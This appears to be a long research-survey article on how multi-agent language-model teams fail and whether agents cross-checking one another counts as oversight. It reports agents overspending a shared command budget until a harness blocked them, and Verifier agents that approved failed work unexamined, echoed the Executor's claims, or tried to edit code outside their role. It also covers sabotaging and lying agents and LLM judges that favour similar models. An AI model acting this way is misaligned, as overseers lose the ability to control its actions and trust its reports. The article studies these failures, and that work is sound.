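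Agents would learn a missing fact from a new observation, such as a look at the dentist's prescription. Talking also helps when one agent has seen something the others haven't. Once Dennis's daughter has called, the team has the fact and could share it in a single message. Heng calls such cases failures of protocol, not impossibilities. By that standard, even the Sonnet 5 cases in which a patient's facts never came together in one context were not impossible, because callers had told the team what it needed.

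Heng illustrated the limit by asking GPT-6 Sol to name the current version of a shared setting from logs of 60 changes. When the last change was visible, the model was right 40 times out of 40. When that change was hidden, three answers were equally possible, and the model was right 12 to 17 times out of 40. More reasoning, a second agent as verifier and a vote among five answers all left the score in that range. Adding one sentence that stated the current version brought it back to 40.

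The theorem is simple, and Heng acknowledges older versions of the idea in reinforcement learning and distributed computing. The theorem is mainly useful as a test to apply before adding more agents or discussion.

### Showing a limit and enforcing it

Agents can overdraw a shared budget even if each one checks its own spending, as happened in the bargaining game. Heng argues that such a limit needs an owner that can see the total and refuse a purchase. A fixed quota for each agent would also work.

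The test of this idea used a task from *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that divides software work among three agents. A Planner reads the full requirements but can't change the code. An Executor changes the code and runs commands, but sees only a short brief. A Verifier checks the result against the requirements. The computer's access permissions enforce these roles, so no agent can do the whole job alone.

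Heng gave teams running GPT-6 Sol a joint limit of 20 commands on one task. Ordinary teams exceeded it in all five runs, using 57 to 72 commands per run. When the agents could see a live count, the median fell from 70 commands to 29, but four of the five runs still exceeded the limit. When the harness blocked every command after the twentieth, all five runs stopped at exactly 20, with between 1 and 32 further attempts blocked in each.

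The zero in that last result was guaranteed, because the program blocked any command after the twentieth. Enforcement apparently didn't harm the work on this task, where the average partial score was 0.874 with it and 0.860 without it. Fixed quotas of 14 commands for the Executor and 6 for the Verifier also prevented teams from exceeding the command budget, with an average score of 0.96, though other conditions differed in those runs.

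In an earlier trial, enforcement failed because the harness counted a different quantity from the one that determined the score, and the teams went over the real limit as before.

The experiments used five runs per arrangement, and the budget result comes from one model and one task. Overspending in four runs out of five is consistent with a true rate between about 28 and 99 percent. Heng, the paper's only author, works at a company called Tote AI and recommends the kind of harness that the paper tests. None of this affects the theorem, but the case for the harness as a general remedy needs larger trials by other people.

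### Where the theorem and enforcement stop

The theorem doesn't explain why teams overspent with the live count in view. At 20 commands, stopping was valid in every situation consistent with what the agents saw, so a policy could have kept them within the limit. Two agents acting at the same moment could exceed a limit by a command or two, but this is unlikely to explain an overrun of nine. The agents seem to have taken some account of the count, because they used far fewer commands when they could see it, but not enough to stop at the limit.

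Opus 5's clinic teams are a similar case, since the acting agent often had all the facts it needed. The theorem establishes when a correct choice is possible, but it does not explain why an agent with the facts makes an incorrect one.

Kim and colleagues found other signs that information can reach a team and go unused. In a sample of 15 tasks, the Planner's messages contained 79 percent of the key terms from the requirements, but the Executor's commands and their results contained only 24 percent. The lower figure understates what got through, because an Executor can satisfy a requirement without repeating its wording. When Verifiers gave a verdict on submissions that failed the benchmark's automatic checks, they approved 49 percent. They approved 22 percent of all failed submissions, including the many for which they gave no verdict. Some Verifiers approved the work without looking at the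 evidence they had access to, so it never entered their contexts. Others repeated the Executor's claim that the work was finished.

Verifiers tried to edit the code 256 times when only the prompts assigned the roles and 72 times when permissions enforced them, but the difference in success rates was too small to distinguish from chance. Teams scored about 16 points more than a single agent on the fifth of tasks where single agents did worst, but 7 to 10 points less on the easier three-fifths.

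Enforcement suits rules that a program can check, such as a maximum number of commands or a ban on placing orders while messages are unread. It can block an agent's invalid actions but, as Heng concedes, it can't make the agent propose a valid one. Blocking bad actions would not help a team of sixteen in which fourteen agents never act. A clinic's software could refuse to end an urgent patient's call without a same-day booking, but it would first need a record of which patients were urgent, and working that out was the agents' job.

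## Debates that settle on a wrong answer

TeamBench's Verifiers only approved or rejected finished work, but agents can also check one another by arguing. In *multi-agent debate*, several agents answer the same question separately, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. After a few rounds, a vote or a judge decides the team's answer. The agents share a transcript, since each has the earlier answers in its context.

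Du and colleagues made the original case for debate in *Improving factuality and reasoning in language models through multiagent debate* (2023). They claimed that models get more facts right and reason better when they criticise one another's answers. Later results conflict. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which discussion beat voting or a single model, and several others in which it made no difference. According to *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues attributed nearly all of the gain to the final vote. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that copies of one model did better when each corrected its own answer alone than when they debated without guidance.

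### A catalogue of failed debates

Accuracy figures show whether a debate helped, but not what happened in it. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents 7,300 tasks from eight datasets, covering medicine, finance, ethics, general knowledge, programming and questions that require several linked facts. Teams usually had three, five or seven agents. They ran on open-weight models, which anyone can download, and most were small.

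In the standard set-up, the agents answered independently in the first round and stated how confident they were. From the second round on, each agent saw the others' previous answers, confidence scores and explanations. The debate ended when all the agents agreed. If they still disagreed after five rounds, a moderator model chose among their answers. The teams got 3,543 tasks wrong, 3,211 of them after more than one round.

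To sort the 3,211 failures, Pitre and colleagues had GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, summarise each debate and write three to eight short descriptions of what had gone wrong, with evidence. The model assigned the descriptions to six broad categories that the researchers had chosen in advance. They then merged near-duplicates, grouped leftover descriptions into new labels and split labels that had grown too large. One debate could have several labels. The resulting taxonomy concentrates on what happens as agents respond to each other, whereas the MAST taxonomy covers the design of a whole system.

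Three human annotators checked the result on 200 of the failed debates. Before seeing any labels, they described the errors in each debate in their own words, and 93.4 percent of those errors fitted one of the specific labels. They then applied the labels themselves, and the automatic labels matched their agreed labels well, with an F1 of 0.84.

Two labels were the most common among the failed debates. *Premature consensus* (60 percent of failed debates) is agreement reached before the agents have checked the evidence or considered a dissenting answer. *Persistent wrong framing* (62 percent) is when agents keep to a mistaken interpretation after someone has offered a correction or an alternative.

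### Failed and successful debates compared

These percentages would mean little if successful debates had similar ones, so Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 successful multi-round debates from the six non-programming datasets and compared them with the failed debates from the same datasets.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |
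| Any failure to recover from an error | 37% | 94% |
| Any coordination failure | 14% | 53% |
| Any reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Any misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |

About nine in ten successful debates contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, so Pitre and colleagues conclude that success depends on whether a team recovers from its mistakes.

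The comparison has a weakness, though. The labelling model was told that the failed debates had failed and had to explain why. For the successful debates, it wasn't told the outcome and was allowed to report no errors. An agreement looks more premature to a reader who knows the answer was wrong.

A smaller data set from the same paper suggests that this matters. For another experiment, the researchers paired a correct debate with an incorrect one on each of 152 questions. A model labelled all 304 debates without knowing the outcomes and found premature consensus in 134, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect debates. The definition was more explicit this time, and the set included programming tasks, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap between 20 and 71 percent probably exaggerates how well premature consensus distinguishes incorrect debates from correct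 ones. Teams may often agree without checking, which does no visible harm when the answer happens to be right.

### The second round and correct minorities

The agents' recorded answers are better evidence, because nobody has to judge whether an agreement was premature. Across the six datasets, most agents started with a wrong answer in 61 percent of debates, and the team reached the right answer in about a third of these. When most agents started with the right answer, the team ended with a wrong one about one time in eleven. So debate corrected more answers than it spoiled, but the team usually kept the answer the majority had at the start.

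On medical questions, teams turned a wrong majority into a correct answer in 56 percent of all debates and a correct majority into a wrong answer in 0.4 percent. On ethical questions, the corresponding figures were 3 percent and 12 percent.

Labelled errors peaked in the second round, when agents first read one another's answers. The share of reasoning errors fell from the first round, while the share of consensus errors rose. In later rounds, agents made fewer new errors, and failures to correct old ones became more prominent. A wrong framing present before the final round usually lasted to the end.

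Agreement is also weaker evidence that an answer is right once the agents have read each other's answers. When all the agents gave the same answer in the first round, having reached it separately, they were right 82 percent of the time. Longer debates ended with the right answer 46 percent of the time. Harder questions must account for much of that difference, but an agent that adopts an answer after reading it four times adds little new evidence for it.

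The agents' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right either. It rose by about 10 points, to 89 out of 100, in debates that ended wrongly, and by about 6 points, to 93, in those that ended correctly. Early agreement also seems to have made agents less attentive to evidence. After a premature consensus, they were 2.8 times as likely as usual to ignore a tool's result later, although this happened in only 12 percent of such debates. The result was available to the team, so the agents appear to have underweighted it.

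Larger teams were more likely to override a correct minority. In teams of three, the final answer matched a correct minority rather than the wrong majority in 7.9 percent of debates, and the team overrode a correct minority in 11.4 percent. In teams of seven, the figures were 2.5 and 17.7 percent. This is partly expected, because a larger team is more likely to include an agent who is right, and a lone dissenter in a team of seven faces six opponents instead of two. But when Pitre and colleagues compared teams of different sizes on the same questions, the larger ones didn't fail significantly less often. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) found that three agents did better than two, so adding a third agent may help even if expanding the team to seven doesn't.

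Retrieval made by far the biggest difference. On two datasets of questions that require several linked facts, giving the agents relevant documents cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 percent. Assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect, and adding a supervisor made the answers more stable without reducing failures. So on these questions, many teams were wrong because they lacked a fact that they couldn't get by debating. Documents also made premature consensus less common overall, presumably because agents could check their answers against them, but consensus problems made up a larger share of the remaining failures.

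### Are different readings rare or just hard to see?

The taxonomy's closest label to silent divergence is for agents that differ in how they interpret the question, its terms or the kind of answer required. It appears in only 98 of the 3,211 failed debates, or 3 percent.

One possible explanation is that such differences really are rare in debates. The agents all receive the same short question and, unlike the agents in the AI Village, don't have days of accumulated memory. They also have to state an answer in every round. Agents A, B and C could all reply "Understood" while having different plans for the database, but in a debate they would have had to say when to migrate.

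The number also depends on which labels the labelling model chose. It labelled only one debate "sycophancy", yet it found 1,053 in which agents agreed because others did, without checking. Different readings could be counted under other labels too. In 351 debates, agents misunderstood the question, and in 55 they treated different answers as equivalent. In another 153, agents appeared to agree but had left a conflict unresolved.

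The labelling model was also given only what the agents wrote. If two agents understand a question differently but arrive at the same answer, the transcript may not show the difference. Pitre and colleagues found that premature consensus was also hard to predict from the agents' messages. When GPT-4.1-mini read the debates up to a given round and predicted whether premature consensus would begin in the next, it did little better than chance. A simple statistical model that used only the agents' answers and confidence scores did considerably better.

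Some differences between agents may persist after they stop expressing them. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked agents to complete statements such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located". To answer "Madrid", a model has to work out that the country is Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. Three scripted peers then all gave one wrong answer, such as "Rome". Depending on the model, between 8 and 90 percent of the agents gave the same wrong answer as these peers.

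Ni and Zou decoded the models' internal states into ranked candidate words just as these agents began their new answers. In one small Qwen model, the original unspoken link ("Spain") was among the top 100 candidates 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated word of the same type. The difference was 22 and 24 points in two other models and only 3 points in a Llama model. An agent that says "Rome" may therefore still be processing the question in a way that leads to "Madrid".

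The result shows that agents can give identical answers while their internal states still carry different premises. It doesn't show that the agent secretly believes its first answer. The link also appeared when Ni and Zou removed that answer from the conversation, so a model may work it out again whenever it reads the question. The 98 debates are best read as a count of the differences the agents stated. They provide little evidence about teams whose members have different instructions and files.

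### Hidden profiles

In an ordinary debate, all the agents start with the same question and usually the same facts. Stasser and Titus (1985) studied groups of people whose members started with different facts. In their design, now called a *hidden profile*, the facts that everyone holds favour the wrong option, and the facts that only individual members hold favour the right one. A group can find the right option only by pooling what its members know.

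Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example with four members, who have to choose a destination in an emergency. They all know that West City lies across a bridge and has hotels with supplies, and that East Town lies beyond a tunnel and has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without much privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it. Each member has one further fact:

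- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together mean the bridge will flood, and the last two mean the tunnel is blocked. That leaves North Hill, which still has a driveway. None of the four facts rules out a destination by itself, and the members don't know which of their facts the others lack. To each member alone, North Hill looks like the worst choice.

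Discussion tends to favour shared facts because more members can mention them. Suppose each of four members mentions each fact they know with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them mentions a given shared fact is 1 − 0.3⁴, or 99 percent. A private fact, which only one member knows, has a 70 percent chance of being mentioned, and the chance that all four private facts are mentioned is 0.7⁴, or 24 percent. Members may also drop a fact that nobody else seems to know, or lose interest in further facts once they appear to agree.

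Groups of people do badly at tasks where the relevant facts are split among members. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that such groups talked much more about facts everyone already had than about facts only one member had. It also found that they were less likely to reach the correct answer than groups whose members all had every fact.

### The same test with language models

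Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 hidden profiles. They wrote three of the tasks themselves, adapted five from studies of people and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents usually solved it when given all the facts and usually failed when given only one agent's share. This separates the difficulty of pooling facts from the difficulty of reasoning about them.

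Across 15 models, teams chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro teams did best, at 67 percent. Models that did better on the complete problem alone didn't reliably make better teams, and some versions of GPT-5 did no better than the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

On the three tasks the researchers wrote, discussion raised human groups' accuracy from 12.5 to 38.5 percent, compared with 60.4 percent for people who had all the facts. It raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 agents from 1 to 23 percent, compared with 73 percent for agents who had all the facts. People therefore fail in much the same way as the agents, though discussion brought them closer to the accuracy possible with all the facts.

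All 15 models are from 2025 or earlier. In August 2026, Anthropic published results for newer ones. Groups of four Claude agents discussed two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property, and then voted. Each model took part in 400 discussions. A majority chose the better option about 85 percent of the time in groups running Mythos 5, but only 17 to 36 percent of the time in groups running the other models, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. A coin toss would have been right half the time, so for most models the vote still followed the misleading shared facts after discussion.

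Mythos 5's result shows that language models can solve hidden profiles. Anthropic reports that success increased with a model's intelligence, which seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding, but Anthropic compared models from one company on its own tasks. The results also don't show what Mythos 5 groups did differently. The groups might have shared more facts or paid more attention to the ones they heard.

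### Facts that nobody stated and facts that nobody used

A group can fail a hidden profile task because a member never mentions a decisive fact, or because the others hear it but give it too little weight. Anthropic mentions both possibilities but did not measure them separately.

Li and colleagues tried to isolate the problem on 18 of their tasks. When the harness added everything an agent knew to its first message, GPT-4.1 teams went from 4 to 93 percent correct and Gemini 2.5 Flash teams from 17 to 98 percent. When an extra agent instead summarised the discussion after each round, GPT-4.1 teams reached only 24 percent, since a summary can't include a fact that nobody has stated. Gemini teams reached 71 percent, so repeating facts that had already been shared helped them a good deal.

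These results suggest that the agents mostly failed to state their facts. However, the forced disclosures came at the start, before the group had settled on anything, so the results don't show what happens when one agent brings up a fact against East Town after the other three have agreed on it.

A short procedure that required agents to share facts worked better than asking them to share everything. When they were only asked, GPT-4.1 teams reached 47 percent accuracy on the three tasks the researchers had written. Under the procedure, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts in each of two rounds and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and what was still uncertain before voting. This raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 teams from 4 to 80 percent on the 18 tasks, and that of two Gemini models to over 70 percent. The procedure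 didn't tell the agents that they had different facts.

Mansuri and colleagues measured the two problems separately in their own hidden profile. Five agents form a hiring panel, and the better candidate is the one with more positive findings. The shared briefing has one finding for the better candidate and three for the weaker. In the hardest version, each agent also has two private findings for the better candidate and one for the weaker. Each agent therefore sees the weaker candidate ahead four to three, but all the findings together put the better candidate ahead eleven to eight. In each of three rounds, an agent recommends a candidate and may reveal one private finding.

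The *evidence pooling rate* is the share of rounds in which the revealed evidence is enough to determine the right answer. The *evidence utilization rate* is the share of those rounds in which the team answers correctly. Teams hardly ever succeeded without enough evidence, so their accuracy is roughly the product of the two rates. If a team pools enough evidence in half of the rounds and answers correctly in 80 percent of those, it will be right about 40 percent of the time.

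Teams of GPT-4o mini, an old model that doesn't reason before answering, pooled more of the decisive evidence than teams of newer reasoning models but used it less well. The reasoning models tended to reveal findings that supported their current choice and withhold those that pointed the other way, so their teams more often lacked decisive facts. Because each agent could reveal only one finding per round, the choice of what to share mattered more than it would in an open discussion.

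### When a correct minority can grow

An agent may also keep its disagreement to itself. Mansuri and colleagues asked agents for both private and public answers and used them to estimate three rates. The withholding rate *c* is how often agents that privately disagree with the majority give its answer in public. The internalisation rate *a* is how often their private answers then change to match. The net correction rate γ is the rate at which agents facing dissent move from wrong to right, minus the rate at which they move from right to wrong.

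Suppose only a few agents in a large team are right. In each round, the team loses some of them, because they go along with the majority and adopt its answer, at a rate of *ca*. It gains others when agents state their disagreement, at a net rate of (1 − *c*)γ. The number of correct agents is therefore multiplied each round by

Λ = 1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ.

The minority grows if Λ is greater than 1, which means that *c* must be below a critical value:

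*c*\* = γ / (γ + *a*).

If *a* is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the critical value *c*\* is about 0.55. A correct minority can then win over the team as long as agents hide their disagreement less than about 55 percent of the time. If agents never adopt the answers they pretend to accept, *a* is 0 and *c*\* is 1, so the minority can win over the team unless agents always hide their disagreement.

As the formula predicts, teams of nine different models gained less from discussion the further their withholding rate exceeded the critical value. The same was true on HiddenBench and a medical test, though not clearly on a set of linked-fact questions. In a direct test with four of the models, the benefit of discussion almost vanished when the harness replaced every public answer with the majority's. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it.

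Reasoning models withheld less but still remained above their critical values, because their private answers moved so readily to the majority's side. Turning reasoning off, or down as far as possible, increased the gain from discussion in all six models tested. In most of the rounds that counted as withholding, however, the evidence revealed so far favoured the majority. An agent that changed its answer may have been weighing that evidence sensibly while the decisive findings remained private, so the results don't necessarily mean that reasoning made the agents timid. The formula doesn't include new evidence, and it underestimates how often teams recover when hidden facts come out.

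### Hearing an expert and splitting the difference

Pappu and colleagues provide a clearer case of agents discounting what other agents tell them. In one of their tasks, four agents rank 15 items by how useful they would be after a yacht fire, and one agent, the expert, has the coast guard's reasoning about the items. When the team didn't know which agent was the expert, its ranking error was 56 percent larger than the expert's. Telling the team who the expert was made no real difference, as its error was still 59 percent larger.

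In the transcripts, the agents appear to compromise. In a similar task about a crash on the moon, the expert explained that spacesuits already control temperature, so a portable heater should not move up the list. Another agent acknowledged the expert's points but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse in the moon task and in a hidden-profile task about choosing a student president. Each agent in the hidden-profile task had private information about one candidate, and telling the team who knew about which candidate reduced the excess error from 66 to 17 percent. These teams ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which are both old models now.

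Facts can also be hard to combine after everyone has shared them. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided computing problems, such as sorting a long list, among up to 100 agents. The agents exchanged plenty of information but often failed to compute the answer, and groups of 50 or more solved none of the hardest problems. In HiddenBench, by contrast, a few stated facts make the answer fairly obvious. Teams of people also have trouble combining shared facts. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), a language model acting as facilitator brought out more of a group's facts but didn't change how the members interpreted or weighed them.

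Instructing agents to defer to a lone dissenter would create a different risk, since the dissenter may be wrong or lying. When Pappu and colleagues told one agent to sabotage the team, the others' habit of compromising seems to have limited the damage. Anthropic tested the same problem with an agent that had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of whom sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 percent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents also did best on hidden profiles, so an agent can be receptive to a single agent's claims without being gullible, provided it checks them.

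## Whether agreement among agents counts as oversight

Agents are *cross-checking* when they review, vote on or confirm one another's outputs. Most people will trust an answer more if several agents have checked it and agree on it. But agreement alone is not *oversight*, which requires someone accountable for a system to find and correct its errors or misconduct. Agreement is also worth less when the checkers tend to make the same mistakes. Engineers studied this problem in human programmers long before language models existed.

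### Twenty-seven programs and one million tests

In *N-version programming*, several people separately write their own programs to the same specification. All the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority's output. If versions fail independently and each fails on one input in a thousand, any two will both fail on only one in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that read simulated radar reflections and decided whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests,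 so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a 28th program they trusted.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 inputs with multiple failures. A difference this large is practically impossible by chance (*z* = 100.51, where 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level).

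About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer checked for only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. The shared faults turned up at both universities, so the students hadn't simply learned them from the same teachers. One of Knight and Leveson's explanations is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same parts.

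Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the programmers had worked casually and tested too little, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where the critics had published failure rates. The critics' main counterexample was a count of identical faults in six programs, but Knight and Leveson found no evidence that anyone had tested whether those programs failed on the same inputs. Programs with seemingly unrelated faults can still fail together. A NASA project whose team included one of the critics did run this test, on 20 programs, and also rejected independence. Another of the critics, Michael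 Lyu, later described the correlation of faults as still "a debatable topic" in Cai, Lyu and Vouk's *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

Both sides could agree that voting helps. In Knight and Leveson's data, single programs failed on 0.07 percent of inputs on average, and a majority vote among three failed on 0.004 percent. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about 0.0001 percent. Knight and Leveson concluded that assuming independence leads people to overestimate a vote's reliability, but they explicitly did not conclude that voting is useless. The question has become practical again because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

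### Do language models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would have picked the same option a third of the time if they had chosen at random. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option 60 percent of the time. On a second set of answers, from 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

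Some of this agreement on errors presumably comes from the questions, since a plausible wrong option can mislead any model that can't work out the answer. But models from the same company also agreed on more of their errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures.

Shared errors matter when one model grades another without an answer key, because the grader will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. In Kim and Garg's data, models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

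Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied this bias directly in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They needed a measure of similarity that doesn't rise just because models are accurate, since two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance, as Cohen's kappa does. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

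Nine models then judged the answers of 39 models, using only their own knowledge. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for the judged model's accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model scored 51 percent.

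Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, the mistakes of models used as checkers will become more alike as people rely on them more. These are correlations, though, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that similarity causes the favourable scores.

### Three checkers and a misleading passage

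A small example shows how much shared errors can matter. Suppose three agents check a yes-or-no question, such as whether it is safe to migrate a database, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong with probability 0.1³ = 0.001 and all three are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. They therefore agree in 73 percent of cases. The share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong is

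0.001 / (0.001 + 0.729) ≈ 0.14%.

Now suppose that all three read the same transcript, and in 5 percent of cases it contains a misleading passage that makes them all err. In the other 95 percent, they err independently with probability *q*. Each is still wrong 10 percent of the time overall, so 0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.10, which gives *q* ≈ 0.053. Then

P(all wrong) = 0.05 + 0.95*q*³ ≈ 0.0501,

P(all right) = 0.95(1 − *q*)³ ≈ 0.808,

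and the share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong is 0.0501 / (0.0501 + 0.808) ≈ 5.8%.

That is over 40 times the earlier figure, although no individual checker has become less accurate. The checkers also agree more often, in 86 percent of cases instead of 73. Anyone who judged the team by how often its members agreed would think it had improved.

The correlation between two checkers' errors, ρ, compares how often both are wrong with how often that would happen by chance. Both are wrong with probability 0.05 + 0.95*q*² ≈ 0.0526, so

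ρ = (0.0526 − 0.1²) / (0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.47.

Survey statisticians use a formula to convert this into an *effective number* of checkers:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, the average of *n* votes varies as much as the average of *n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.47, three checkers give *n*ₑ = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.47) ≈ 1.5. As *n* grows, *n*ₑ approaches 1/ρ, so it never exceeds about 2.1. By this measure, a hundred agents reading the same transcript provide less information than three independent ones. A majority vote of any size will still be wrong in the 5 percent of cases where the passage misleads every checker.

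### Nine judges worth about two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the same formula to real models. Nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one the majority of 100 people had chosen.

The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. A majority vote was right on 72 percent of the pairs, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes hardly helped.

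Using models from different companies didn't make their errors independent. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Some sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a model marked wrong may have read a pair differently from the human majority. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because Kohli got an effective number of 2.0 on a separate test that didn't use those majority readings as its answers.

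*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. Its judges chose the better of two replies, and the table gives results for 400 pairs.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
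| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six Gemini, GPT, Claude and Grok models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Those six and the five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The most accurate trio of judges also had the most correlated errors, although its members came from three different companies. Mistakes in the test may explain part of this correlation. If a reference answer is wrong, accurate judges will all appear to err on it together, which would raise the measured correlation most for judges with few real errors. Hossain and colleagues say their experiment doesn't identify the cause.

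The table also shows that the effective number is a poor guide to accuracy. The five small models were more independent than the leading trio but much less accurate. Mixing strong and weak models doubled the effective number of the six stronger models and raised the accuracy of their majority vote by 1.5 points, but the trio was still more accurate. On 300 pairs from a different data set, the mixed group was the most accurate.

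*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result on a legal test. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

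### Where cross-checking works

Cross-checking is most useful when a wrong answer can be exposed without relying on anyone's opinion. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026) describes teams of agents that look for quantum algorithms and write proofs that they are correct. An agent could make its task easier, perhaps by accident, by weakening the theorem it has to prove or adding an assumption. So a separate program checks every submission against a specification that the agents can't change. This checker doesn't read the agents' discussion, so a misleading passage there can't make it accept an invalid proof. It can't detect mistakes in the specification itself, so the researchers still have to get that right.

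Agents can also be good checkers when they run their own tests. In *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (2026), a verifier agent wrote its own code, ran more than 6,000 tests on a team's formulas and sent back the failures. The verifier may well have been prone to some of the same mistakes as the other agents, but a failed test is evidence that doesn't depend on the verifier's opinion of the formula.

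*The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) proposes "Agent Management Science", the study of how to organise and oversee agents. It borrows ideas from research on human organisations, including groupthink, which is related to premature consensus. The paper reports that agents working on a mathematical problem tend to settle on one line of reasoning and stay with it. Its system works in phases, exploring alternative approaches and having a team check each promising answer.

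They tested the phased organisation on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level problems, using GPT-6.1 Sol in every arrangement. Independent agents solved 8 problems (35 percent), a team of four solved 13 (57 percent) and the phased organisation solved 18 (78 percent). The sample is small, but solving ten more problems than independent agents is a large gain for a change in organisation alone. These figures don't separate the benefit of checking from the benefit of exploring more approaches. The two probably depend on each other, since exploration produces more wrong answers for the checkers to reject.

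Mathematics suits this approach because spotting a gap in a proof is often easier than finding the proof. On another test, ten agents did better as one group on some tasks and as separate teams on others, by up to 13 points. Lattimer and colleagues also warn that a team of similar models has less independent judgment than a team of people.

Software bugs are another favourable case. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, the 45 agents reviewed one another's findings, but a separate agent made the final decision on whether each flaw was real and new. So Anthropic did not treat the group's agreement as sufficient.

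### When a check is oversight

These results show that cross-checking can make answers better. Whether it also provides oversight is a separate question, and the word itself causes some confusion. Goel and colleagues use "AI oversight" for any use of models to evaluate or train other models. In the narrower sense used here, a check should count as oversight only if it meets four conditions:

- The checker's errors differ from those of the agent it checks.
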